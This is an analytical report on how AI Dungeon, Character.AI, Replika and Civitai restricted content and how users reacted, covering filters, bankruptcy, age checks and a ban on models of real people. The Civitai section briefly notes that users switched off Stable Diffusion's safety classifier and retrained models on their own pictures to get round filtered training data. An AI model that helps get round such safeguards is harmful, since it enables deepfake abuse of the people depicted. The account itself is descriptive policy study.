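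Other players went to HoloAI, a similar paid service, or KoboldAI, free software for running open-weight models. It is unclear how many did so, or how many regular players AI Dungeon had before and after the filter. The game survived, and in April 2026 Latitude said that its community had grown to millions of players and tens of thousands of creators. That total presumably includes people who tried the game only once.

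AI Dungeon's players could leave more easily than Reddit's protesters because a story in progress is only text. NovelAI let new users load their old files and continue their stories. This mattered because some players had come to regard their characters almost as family, as CoreWeave observes. *Technically Love* (2026) found in Reddit posts about AI romance that users likewise recommended alternatives to one another when Character.AI and Replika later tightened their limits.

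### Did the objectors accept the rule?

Nobody seems to have counted how many objectors accepted the ban and opposed only its enforcement, so the evidence is a handful of quotations and journalists' impressions. Wired reported that upset users understood why Latitude would police published stories but thought it went too far by reading private ones. The players who spoke to Vice agreed that the company had a duty to moderate. One Discord user wrote on the first day that a ban on underage content might be "perfectly acceptable to almost everyone", but worried about the "creeping nature of such censorship", meaning that Latitude would gradually extend the rule.

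Other evidence suggests that some players objected to the ban itself. Utah Business wrote that many users understood the change but "many more" did not, though the change could mean either the ban or the way Latitude handled it. TechSpot (2021) reproduced a player's list of five objections. Four concerned execution: the invasion of privacy, a broken filter, a model that still produced the forbidden content, and too little transparency. In the fifth, the player asked how the ban would protect any real person, which is an objection to the ban itself when the stories are fiction and nobody else reads them.

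Users' stated acceptance of this rule is also weaker evidence of their views than usual. Few people would tell a reporter, even under a nickname, that they opposed a ban on sexual content involving minors. Someone who had lost forbidden material had good reason to talk instead about privacy or wrongly flagged mentions of laptops. The quotations therefore probably overstate agreement with the rule's aim, by an amount that cannot be estimated. Most of the documented mistakes were real, however, and people who had never wanted the forbidden content had plenty to complain about.

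The most serious rival to the procedural explanation is that players lost adult content they were still allowed to write. Latitude promised to go on supporting consensual adult stories, violence and profanity, so its stated policy took nothing from these players. But adult fiction was a large part of what people wrote, and a filter for sexual scenes involving children is likely to make many of its mistakes on sexual scenes between adults. By August, OpenAI's wider filters were also stopping players from continuing stories that Latitude's policy allowed, so a player who accepted the published rule could still have lost most of what they used the game for. The Discord user had been right to expect the restrictions to spread, although the spread came from OpenAI, Latitude's supplier.

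The loss of privacy could have caused a revolt even if the filter had produced no false positives. The most prominent critic in Wired's coverage, a player who claimed to have written over a million words with the game, said the community felt betrayed because Latitude would read "private fictional literary content". NovelAI also seems to have thought privacy was a large part of the appeal, since it advertised full encryption alongside freedom of expression. This is some evidence about motives, because companies usually advertise what they think customers have been missing, but NovelAI made the two promises together, so it is impossible to tell which one attracted players.

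Declining quality is the weakest of the rival explanations, at least for the first weeks. Some players did complain that the writing wandered or turned sexual without prompting, but they had been saying so since 2019, and veterans had praised the improvement that came with GPT-3. Players who left for NovelAI generally moved to a less capable model. Its storytelling model was based on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, while the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. People who mainly wanted better prose would have had little reason to switch. NovelAI did offer freer editing, which may have attracted some authors regardless of the filter.

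The timing fits a mixture of causes. The protest began on April 26 with unexplained errors, and players were already worried about privacy as well as censorship. Latitude had not yet said that staff would review stories, so that announcement cannot have started the protest. The anger grew over the next two days as players learned about the review and the leak. Latitude's silence and the filter's inaccurate blocking seem to have set off the protest, and the review gave players who had never encountered the filter a reason to join.

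### What loosening the filter repaired

Latitude kept the ban and changed almost everything else. In a mid-August 2021 announcement, which Techdirt quotes, it described an agreement with OpenAI. If a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of stopping. Those models were slower, so writers of adult fiction could carry on but got a worse service than other players. Product quality therefore became a fair complaint after August, even if it hadn't been one in April.

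That month Latitude also stopped reading private stories by hand. It later adopted what it calls the "Walls Approach", which limits what the AI will write but does not punish players for reaching those limits. It changed its main AI supplier and rearranged its systems so that they no longer depended on one company. This matters for a small developer because a supplier's filters can disrupt its game. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) reports that OpenAI's filters disrupted some players' combat scenes when researchers tested their own role-playing game on OpenAI's models. The paper suggests running a private model without such restrictions.

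Latitude says that players now rarely have trouble with the filters. If that is true, it supports the idea that enforcement was the main problem, since the ban on sexual content involving minors is still in force. But the company is judging its own work, and the people who objected most strongly may have left. Latitude also ended staff review and player bans at roughly the same time as it restored the adult stories that OpenAI's filter had been blocking, so players could have returned for any of these reasons. Only ending the review and the bans improved procedure, and Latitude gave players no vote on the new arrangement.

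Latitude's pages on the filter, the bans and both leaks are unusually frank, but it wrote them after it had changed its practices, so they can't have done much to calm the original protest. They may have helped later. The company says that when someone broke into its servers in August 2022, it told players immediately, and Walton answered questions on Discord.

### Content limits in the game now

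The game now treats private and published work differently, which is close to what the critics in Wired had asked for. The table draws on Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* and *Community Guidelines*.

| | Private single-player story | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | The AI should not write anything that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children | Wider rules, plus four age ratings |
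| Who checks | Software only | Software and moderators |
| If something goes wrong | The player sees a message with ways to continue, and faces no penalty | The creator can ask for a human review of a rating, or dispute a decision by email |

For private stories, the game produces several possible replies and shows one that passes the filter. This is an easy way to hide false positives. If the filter wrongly rejects 2% of replies and its errors are independent, three replies would all fail on only 8 turns in a million, compared with 20,000 for a single reply. The errors won't be independent, though, because the same scene produces all three replies. In a scene with children in it, where the filter might reject half of all replies, all three would still fail on one turn in eight. Players also don't learn that the filter rejected the earlier replies. That is less troubling than the vague answers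 in Zheng and colleagues' chatbot experiment, since the replacement is presumably a full reply and not a weakened one.

Players can set stricter limits for themselves. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* describes three levels, roughly equivalent to PG, PG-13 and R films, with the strictest as the default. A separate setting controls which published stories a player sees, so someone can write adult fiction without seeing other people's. An outside company, Hive, scores the AI's text against the chosen level. Latitude says Hive deletes the text immediately and that nobody looks at it.

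According to Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, staff read players' input only when a player gives permission for support or submits it as feedback. Players largely have to trust this, as they did in 2021, because they can't see inside the company's systems. For published work, moderators settle disputes and grey areas at their discretion, and Latitude may change the guidelines "at any time, with or without notice".

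## Character.AI and Replika: filters on roleplay

AI Dungeon's players could take their stories to a rival service because a story is only text, but an AI character is much harder to move. People who use Character.AI and Replika may talk to the same character for months or years, and its behaviour depends on the company's model and filter as well as on what the user has written. Users often describe a tighter filter as a change in the character's personality. Both companies restricted romantic or sexual roleplay with little explanation. Character.AI did much better in October 2025, when it gave reasons and almost a month's notice before ending open-ended chat for under-18s, although this change also took the most away from users.

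### Characters that other people talk to

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021, according to The American Bazaar. Its users write characters and publish them for others to chat with. The author normally supplies a greeting, which opens every conversation and provides the model's first information about the character. Authors can also add a description and a definition of up to 32,000 text characters.

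Lee and Joseph (2025) collected 2.1 million English-language greetings by about a million users for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*. By their conservative estimate, about one character in four came from an existing fandom, such as that of a game or television series. Only 33% of characters in the sample had a long description, and only 4% had a definition. The median character had one like.

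A typical author therefore loses little when the company removes a character, but a few lose a substantial piece of writing, and anyone who has been talking to the character loses it too. One Reddit user was searching for a bot they had chatted with for at least a year and did not know whether it still existed. A filter can also spoil a character without deleting it. For example, a villain doesn't work if the model will no longer threaten anyone, even though the author's text is intact. In the EU, an author probably has a right to be given reasons for a removal but not for a filtered reply.

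Characters from fandoms have a further problem, because someone else owns the originals. In 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters without permission (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The users who had written such characters were not a party to the dispute, though their work was at stake.

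### Guessing at the filter

Character.AI's written rules clearly prohibit pornography, and in mid-2024 a spokesperson said that such content was not supported and "won't be supported at any point in the future". The filter's limits on romance, violence and other dark material are much less clear. *Technically Love*, the study of Reddit posts about AI romance, quotes a user who had managed a sex scene with a character one month, could not kiss her neck the next, and asked, "Was the filter reinforced this month?" Another user, who used the service to vent, found that the filter now blocked even comforting replies.

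Users were organising around the filter early on. In the study's data, the first post from the main Character.AI forum dates from October 4, 2022, and the first from r/CharacterAi_NSFW, a separate forum for adult content, dates from December 16. The data include only posts in which people disclosed a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI, so both forums may be somewhat older.

The best-documented episode of confusion came in June 2024. According to 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*, users noticed that their characters had become curt, forgetful and repetitive and no longer responded to romantic roleplay. One user, who said they did not use the site "for spicy things", blamed the filter when a character from the fighting game *Street Fighter* refused to fight. The company told 404 Media that it had made no major changes, but that it was always running tests and some users might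 have encountered one.

The company and the users could both have been right, since a test that is small for the company can be a complete change for the people in it. Tests also make consistency hard to judge. Two people talking to the same character on the same day may get different behaviour, so comparing notes on a forum adds to the confusion.

These users were annoyed rather than distressed. One told 404 Media that the filter was boring for people who like dark stories, and said they sometimes closed the app when it kept appearing. Another missed the better version but had other hobbies. The outlet asked about distress because of what had happened at Replika the year before.

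### Replika's lost feature

Replika gives each user an AI companion, which many treat as a friend or partner. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic roleplay without announcing it. Users found out when their companions stopped responding as before. Luka later restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

404 Media reports that many users went into crisis because characters they had spent months or years with seemed to reject or abandon them. *Technically Love* found that users likewise described software updates as break-ups and content filters as boundaries set by their partner. One subscriber wrote that the company had replaced their companion with "a safe zone rated PG-13 Replika" and asked how to get the old one back. Earlier studies that the paper reviews also found that romantic relationships with Replika were highly sensitive to model updates and changes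 in moderation.

This gives explanation a different role than it has in the research on deleted posts. A Reddit user whose post disappears knows that a moderator or a bot removed it, but a Replika user whose companion turns cold may think it has lost interest. With an announcement, users would at least have known that the company was responsible. The researchers recommend advance notice, gradual introduction and explanations inside the app for such changes. None of these would have restored what people had lost, and subscribers could still have complained that they had paid for it.

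It is hard to say how common the distress was. Neither 404 Media nor *Technically Love* counts the people affected, and the study's posts come from users willing to discuss an AI relationship in public. Nine in ten of those users posted only once, so the study cannot follow individuals from before the change to after it. The harm does seem to have been more serious than a spoiled story. 404 Media mentions a Stanford study in which some users credited Replika with saving their lives, and people who rely on a product that much can presumably suffer when it changes overnight.

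Luka restored the feature only for earlier users, which made up for their loss but left the restriction in place for people who joined later. Those newer users had never had a companion without it. If users had mainly objected to the lack of consultation, the remedy would have done little for them, since Luka did not give anyone a say in future changes. No survey of users before and after the reversal is available to check how far it satisfied them.

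The reversal did not fully restore trust. In a later post, a user whose Replika had stopped taking part in erotic roleplay wrote that it was "a lot like what happened a few years ago" and asked whether the company had removed the feature again. The change may have been a fault or a temporary quirk of the model, but the earlier unannounced removal gave users good reason to suspect another.

Protest forums appeared quickly. *Technically Love* collected its first post from r/ReplikaRefuge on February 16, 2023, from r/Replika_uncensored on February 23, and from a forum for the rival app Paradot on February 28, as one would expect if users were looking to leave. However, the two protest forums contributed only 50 posts to the study, compared with 1,655 from the main Replika forum. The main forum's posts go back to 2017, so the comparison is uneven, but most people who wanted to talk about Replika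 evidently kept doing so there.

### Counting the complaints

*Technically Love* also provides the best available evidence on how much of the discussion concerned filters. Its researchers started with about 1.4 million posts from 60 Reddit forums and narrowed them to 3,292 in which people described their own romantic or sexual use of an AI companion. Software sorted these posts into 28 topics, and the researchers read a sample from each topic to name it. About a quarter of the posts (847) concerned how companies run their services.

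| Topic | Posts |
|---|---|
| Complaints about filters and policies | 169 |
| Limited features and moving to another app | 137 |
| Dissatisfaction with updates | 133 |
| Alternatives and comparisons | 123 |
| Free and paid versions | 112 |
| Instability and censorship | 89 |
| Deleted bots and chats | 84 |

The two topics explicitly about filters or censorship total 258 posts, or about 8% of all posts. That is fewer than these communities' reputation for complaining about censorship would suggest, and far fewer than the 1,022 posts on technical matters such as bugs, logins and image features. The count is probably an underestimate, because the software gave each post only one topic. Someone who wrote that an update had ruined their character might have been describing a filter, but the study would have counted the post under updates.

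The odds that a post complained about how companies run the services rose by about 36% a year, while posts about the relationships themselves became a smaller share of the discussion. Individual users did not necessarily become more critical, because affectionate users may have stopped posting or new users may have arrived with more complaints.

The two topics about other apps, with 260 posts in total, require even more caution as a measure of migration. The paper's example for the first is a user who prefers Paradot because its avatar notices when you open the app, which has nothing to do with content rules. In its example for the second, a Character.AI user had tried a rival called Chai, was shocked when the first character claimed to be a paedophile, and asked for a good alternative. Users who leave a strict service can end up on one with too little moderation, which is probably why some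 who dislike a filter stay.

Few of the posters considered companies' secrecy about their rules reason enough to stop using the apps. Several did leave a particular app after failing to reach anyone at the company, most often about deleted chats, hidden account restrictions or the removal of characters they had made, and they usually moved to another companion app. This is modest evidence for the procedural explanation, since they left partly because nobody would hear their complaints, but the paper gives no count of them.

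### Ending open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI restricted teenagers' use of its chatbots after a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, which *The New York Times* reported in October 2024. He had spent much of his last weeks talking to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and their conversations included talk of suicide. The company then stopped its characters from being romantic with teenagers, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. It also added a link to a suicide prevention line and reminders after an hour of chat, and promised parental controls.

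More families sued, and the company went much further. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on October 29, 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that about 10% of the service's 20 million users would leave the app, but this is better read as the share who would lose the chat, since they could still use other parts of the service, such as making videos and stories.

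This was much more open than anything either company had done before. The company said it acted because of questions from regulators, news reports and doubts about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It thereby conceded that a better filter would not have solved the problem. It told KQED, in *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, that it had announced the change in the app, on its blog, in its help centre and on Reddit and Discord so that users could adjust. It also consulted experts on teenagers' online safety and gave users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

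Futurism points out that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits, which accused the company of releasing a reckless and negligent product. A company facing litigation has obvious reasons not to discuss it, and few readers can have been unaware of the suits, but a teenager who relied on the blog post alone would have missed a large part of the reason for the decision.

Users also had no influence on the decision. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that it would not change regardless of any backlash, according to CCStartup, and the company apologised to its teenage users. MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) describes the company's argument in court, four months earlier, that users have a right under the First Amendment, the US constitution's protection of free speech, to receive what generative AI produces. The two positions are compatible,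 since a right against the government would not oblige a company to offer anything, but they suggest that the company valued users' rights mainly as a legal defence.

Teenagers were upset all the same, as the title of Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* indicates. There seem to be no figures on how many stopped using the service, lied about their age or went to a rival. The company offered them a replacement called Stories, in which they choose characters and make decisions as a structured plot unfolds. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* reports that safety advocates were unconvinced by Stories too.

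### Protecting people who reject the protection

Whether teenagers resent this rule has little bearing on whether it is right. The families allege that the service contributed to their children's deaths and sexual exploitation. Common Sense Media's *Character.AI*, a review by a group that advises parents, concludes that nobody under 18 should use it. These are serious grounds for a restriction, and a well-run consultation with teenagers who resent the rule would not have weakened them.

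The claims are still allegations, and it is difficult to show that a chatbot caused a suicide. A teenager may spend hours talking to a character because they were already lonely or depressed. But a company has to decide before there is proof, and leaving a dangerous service open could lead to teenagers' deaths, which is much worse than needlessly taking away a pastime and perhaps some comfort.

Restriction can also cause harm. Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that cutting teenagers off could itself lead to self-harm and asked the state to issue a public warning, KQED reports. The experience of Replika's users makes this fear plausible. The two-hour limit and the lists of resources seem intended to reduce this danger, and they are a reason to value fair procedure even where users have no claim to a veto. Four weeks' notice might not persuade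 a teenager that the rule is right, but it gives them time to find somebody else to talk to.

Users' anger at a rule meant to prevent attachment does not by itself show that the rule is needed, even if the most upset users are the most attached. Dependence can distort judgement, and *Technically Love* includes posts by people asking for help to stop using Character.AI to cope. But the same reasoning could be used to dismiss any complaint from people who care about a service. A fairer test is whether the rule protects the people it is meant for without restricting many others.

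Character.AI's restriction on chats for under-18 users depends on identifying them. Kentucky, which in January 2026 became the first state to bring a suit of this kind, argued that the restriction only applied to people who reported being under 18 (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026). If so, the rule mostly burdened honest teenagers. The company had planned from the start to also use technology that would detect minors from their conversations and behaviour on the platform (Edwards, 2025, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*).

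Detection of that kind also wrongly flags some adults. Suppose that 2 million of the 20 million users are minors, and that the system flags 90% of them but also 5% of adults. It would flag 1.8 million minors and 900,000 adults, so one flag in three would be a mistake. That is a much lower share than for the earlier hypothetical filter, because minors make up a far larger share of users than forbidden prompts do of all prompts. Even so, 900,000 adults would have to prove their age to continue a conversation.

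Adults might accept age checks if they got less filtering in return. A company that reliably keeps children out of open-ended chat has less reason to filter adults as though children were present, and OpenAI at one point promised its users that exchange. Character.AI's adult users seem to have got both age checks and more filtering.

### Advertisements, cheaper models and age checks

In 2026 Character.AI's users revolted over several changes at once. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* lists more advertisements, tighter usage limits for free users, promotion of a new video feature, new content restrictions, intrusive age checks and the replacement of several popular models with a set called PipSqueak 2. The reporter had never seen a user base so uniformly upset. The main forum filled with posts about quitting, and users opened new forums with names like CharacterAIRevolution and Characterai_rebellion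 to organise resistance or look for alternatives.

The filter was probably not the main grievance. None of the post titles and comments that 404 Media quotes mentions it, and several are about the model. A staff thread asking for feedback on the new model, PipSqueak 2, drew about 1,000 comments, almost all negative. One user told the reporter that the model felt "lobotomized" and tended to narrate the action without taking part in the dialogue. Because staff had asked about the model, the quotations lean towards it and can't show how much anger about filters there was elsewhere.

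A stricter filter might make a character duller, but Character.AI's own account provides another cause. In the bankruptcy case, its chief executive, Colin Adams, wrote that the company had cut costs by moving to cheaper chips and by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays this from 404 Media's reporting. If the company had explained the switch when it happened, fewer users might have blamed censorship, though not many companies would volunteer that they were using a cheaper model.

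The changes also differ in what a fairer procedure could have achieved:

| Change | Likely reason | What better procedure might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements and usage limits | Cost of running the service | Little, beyond giving notice |
| New models | Cost, at least in part | Let users keep an old model or compare before the switch |
| Age checks | Lawsuits and regulators | Give adults a quick way to correct mistakes |
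| Content restrictions | Lawsuits and regulators, perhaps advertisers | Explain the limits and fix wrongly blocked scenes |

The usage figures suggest that people did leave, but they don't show why. The company had about 20 million monthly users in October 2024 and reported a similar number a year later. In October 2026, Adams put the figure at about 12 million in a sworn declaration, which *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) examines. Losing every self-declared minor would account for only about 2 million of the 8 million drop. More minors may have used the service than admitted it, the company may have changed how it counts users, and the figure in the declaration is undated.

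Some of the fall may predate the ban on teenagers' chat. In mid-2024 a venture capitalist put the site's traffic at more than 250 million visits a month. Jones cites an estimate of 184 million for late 2025 from the analytics firm Similarweb. These numbers come from different sources and exclude the mobile app, so they are poor evidence by themselves. Those who stayed used it for an average of two hours a day.

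When Luka, the maker of Replika, and Character.AI changed their services, how much they told users had little to do with how much influence users had. Luka announced nothing in 2023 and then restored the feature, at least for existing customers. Character.AI gave its fullest explanation for the decision it had ruled out changing. One possible reason is commercial, since many of the people angry with Replika were paying adults who wanted a feature back, whereas teenagers on Character.AI had become a source of lawsuits. A company may also find it easier to explain a decision clearly when that decision is final.

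### Bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The filings don't support the view that its filters caused this by driving users away, though some users had predicted that they would. Adams blamed high running costs, lawsuits and regulators, and Rijo reports that the lawsuits and regulators had scared off investors. Koebler writes that, according to the company, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

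The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its highest monthly revenue had been $5.3 million. In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. To break even on the same costs, it would have needed about 2.6 times its revenue, and extra users would have raised those costs. Revenue grew while users protested. Monthly subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, and monthly advertising income rose fivefold in the last 13 months of that period.

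A laxer filter might have kept more subscribers, though nobody can say how many. But it would probably also have brought more lawsuits and made advertisers nervous. The restrictions on teenagers may have cost the company some advertising income, though its total advertising income still rose.

Users had very little standing in the bankruptcy. The company told the court that its roughly 163 million current and past users were not creditors and that notifying them all, even by email, would cost too much (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). It informed them through its blog and platform. The first notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), is plain and fairly complete. In it, the company said that the platform would close if no suitable buyer appeared, that subscriptions continued, and that users could export their data or delete their accounts.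 An export saves the text of a conversation but not the model that played the character.

State attorneys general spoke up for the users instead. Two days after the filing, dozens of them told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. The officials of 39 states and the District of Columbia later set nine conditions on user data, but the draft sale contract contained none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). A later agreement with a buyer depended on a court order transferring users' chats without further consent. AI Dungeon's players had objected in 2021 to employees reading their private stories, and Character.AI was now proposing to sell intimate conversations to an outside buyer.

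On December 2 the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform at auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. The buyer was an investment vehicle formed the month before. Disney, which had objected to the use of its characters a year earlier, won a licence to some of the company's technology and other assets for $20 million. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

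The company says the service will continue and users' data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. This protects teenagers' private conversations. It presumably also means that characters written by teenagers will disappear, including any that adults still talk to, and that those teenagers have until the sale closes to save what they wrote.

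## Civitai: the 2025 rules on image models

Character.AI and Replika run their models on their own servers, so when they tightened a filter, the change applied to every user. A company can't do this to people who have already downloaded its model. In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0 of the image generator Stable Diffusion after filtering sexual images out of the training data. The new model drew nudity badly however users worded the prompt. Many users complained and kept using version 1.5, which had come out a month earlier.

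Another reason was that version 2.0 interpreted prompts differently, so carefully refined prompts, especially ones naming an artist, no longer worked as they used to. The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people. Stability AI loosened it two weeks later in version 2.1, but the older model stayed popular. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that the two most popular versions on Hugging Face around January 2025 were 1.5 and XL, a larger model from 2023, with 5 million monthly downloads between them.

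Stability AI's earlier restrictions had been even easier to escape. Version 1.0 came with usage terms and a classifier that blocked explicit pictures. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), users could easily switch the classifier off, and nobody could enforce the terms on a model running on a private computer. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, but users can get around it by retraining a model on a small collection of their own pictures. The websites where people find models are therefore among the few places where a rule can still have much effect, and Civitai is the largest of these for image models.

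### A site for models and add-ons

Civitai opened in 2022. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Users mostly share adapters, small add-ons that teach an existing model a drawing style, a character or a particular person's face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 221,304 adapters and 9,948 complete models in January 2025.

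An adapter works only with a compatible model, which gives users another reason not to upgrade. At least 21 of the 30 most downloaded adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's data were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so anyone who left that model would have had to do without them. The list exaggerates how popular 1.5 still was, because older files have had longer to collect downloads.

People can run the models on their own computers or use them on Civitai's generator by paying in Buzz, the site's currency, which costs a dollar per thousand. Creators receive Buzz in tips and when other people use their models, so a creator whose model disappears may lose some income as well as the work.

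Wagner and Cetinic found that 33,804 of the site's adapters, about 15%, were flagged as depicting a real person. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of about 430 each.

Civitai's rules at the time prohibited mature or suggestive pictures of real people on the site but allowed models of real people. A model could therefore stay up as long as its sample pictures followed this rule, whatever people made with it after downloading it. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes online groups that used these models to make pornography of actresses, streamers and women with little public profile.

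Civitai did not fully enforce even its rule about what appeared on the site. Ghosh and colleagues studied 4,847 requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025, in which users offered Buzz for a particular model or picture. They confirmed that 323 asked for a model or picture of a real person, and some of these asked for explicit material.

### April to July 2025

Civitai had faced an outside rule before. In December 2023 it added a new filter to its image generator, which another company, OctoML, was then running. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* quotes a user who complained that 90% of the site was "NSFW" (not safe for work, meaning sexual or otherwise adult). The chief executive, Justin Maier, had argued that less than 20% was rated PG-13 or above. Wagner and Cetinic cite an academic count that put the adult share of images at 56% in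 October 2023. Civitai soon announced that it had found a possible new supplier and that adult pictures might return "as soon as tomorrow".

Payment firms were much harder to replace. In January 2025 they told Civitai to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. In April Civitai instead banned several kinds of content. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* lists them, including incest, self-harm, fetishes involving bodily fluids, guns pointed at people, and hypnosis and other "mind-altered states". Civitai also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on it.

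This did not satisfy Civitai's card payment processor. Civitai announced that it would pause card payments from May 23, after which users could not buy Buzz or start a membership by card, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports.

The day before the cut-off, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) banned every model and picture of a real person. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities, and innocent pictures as well as sexual ones. Civitai's example was fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. The company said it had to finish the removal that week so it could continue talks with "specialist payment partners". The removal affected a large part of the site, and the talks carried no promise of a deal.

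Creators who wanted to move their models off Civitai soon had fewer places to take them. In July, its rival Tensor.Art said it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities, also because of payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Kamachee and colleagues surveyed such sites around October 2025 and noted that Tensor.Art moderated adult content, so the restriction seems to have lasted at least a few months.

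At the end of July 2025, Stability AI prohibited the use of its models to generate sexually explicit content. Civitai told users in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that Stability AI's core models would no longer be available in the site's generator. The new terms could do little about copies people had already downloaded. In November 2026, Civitai still let users train new adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

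### What the notice said

Civitai handled its ban better than Latitude and Luka, which had introduced theirs without warning. It announced the rule, explained which works it covered, gave a reason and let uploaders keep access to those works for "a short period". It also admitted that many creators would be frustrated.

Civitai's explanation was not entirely accurate, however. It cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act, and told users that "we have to comply". The Take It Down Act deals with publishing intimate images without consent, and the relevant part of the AI Act mainly requires companies to label or mark synthetic media. Neither law required a website to delete harmless drawings of real people such as Harrison Ford. The laws probably did make payment firms more nervous, but the ban had to happen that week because the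 firms demanded it.

Civitai (2025) also did not tell users about the January ultimatum until October, when a post introduced it with "Let me share what really happened." In April, the company had written only in general terms about scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public. If it had been open about the ultimatum from the start, creators would have had four more months to prepare.

Giving creators more time would also have given users more time to copy the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users began organising an archive on Discord after the earlier changes, and that the effort sped up once Civitai announced the ban on real people. The group soon had more than 100 members. By May 27, when Maiberg searched the site, many models had already gone, and one member complained that thousands could no longer be backed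 up. Civitai had not strictly broken its promise, because it had guaranteed continued access only to the person who uploaded a model.

This makes advance notice more complicated than it was at Character.AI, where four weeks' warning helped teenagers and did little harm to anyone else. At Civitai, every extra day of public downloads would have let more people obtain a model of somebody's face. A site can avoid this conflict by stopping public downloads at once while letting the model's author retrieve the file and dispute the decision. Civitai's notice described roughly this approach, though the hurry seems to have come from its payment partners.

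### Where the models and users went

More than 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face. This is roughly one in seven if Civitai removed about as many as Wagner and Cetinic had counted in January. The true share that survived is higher, because people also kept private copies and used other sites. The reuploads were still a large increase for Hugging Face, where Hawkins and colleagues had found almost 200 models of real people in December 2024, although they had left out models with few downloads.

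Hugging Face's rules were already stricter than Civitai's on this point, since they forbid sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. When the newsletter Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of offending models in July 2025, the company removed only some of them and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Its spokesperson asked people to report such material, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In June 2026 most of those uploaders still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their models were gone. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many other such models still on the site, including more than a dozen by one user that targeted prominent political figures.

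Maiberg expected the ban to hamper people who make this material only for a short time. Kamachee and colleagues are more optimistic about such measures in general, arguing that extra difficulty reduces harm even when it can't prevent it. The numbers are compatible with both views. People determined to find a particular model often could, but most of the models did not turn up on Hugging Face, and a casual visitor to Civitai would no longer come across them. The best test would be a count of the pornographic pictures made before and after the ban, but none is available.

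There is less evidence about how many ordinary creators left. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an article posted on Civitai, found 12% fewer published generations in the first four days of July than in the same days of March to June, on average. That period was short and included a US national holiday. The number of people buying Buzz fell much further, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Most of that drop probably came from the loss of card payments, which left users with gift cards and cryptocurrency, so it is weak evidence of how they felt about the rules.

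### Can a payment firm make a legitimate rule?

Civitai presented itself as a victim of the payment firms alongside its users. It told users that it was frustrated too, that it had approached every processor that would listen, and that it had "decided to stop asking" for permission. Those who believed this had less reason to resent the company, and some may have stayed as a result.

Creators could excuse Civitai and still reject the rule. Few artists would think a payment processor is entitled to decide what they may draw. The processor in this case was also unnamed, gave users no reasons and heard no objections. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their removals but places no such duty on the firms that handle their payments. Civitai could pass on the demand, but a creator who asked what was wrong with a picture of a hypnotist could hardly expect to learn more than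 that the processor had insisted on the rule. By Leventhal's criteria, this is a poor procedure even if Civitai announced the result politely.

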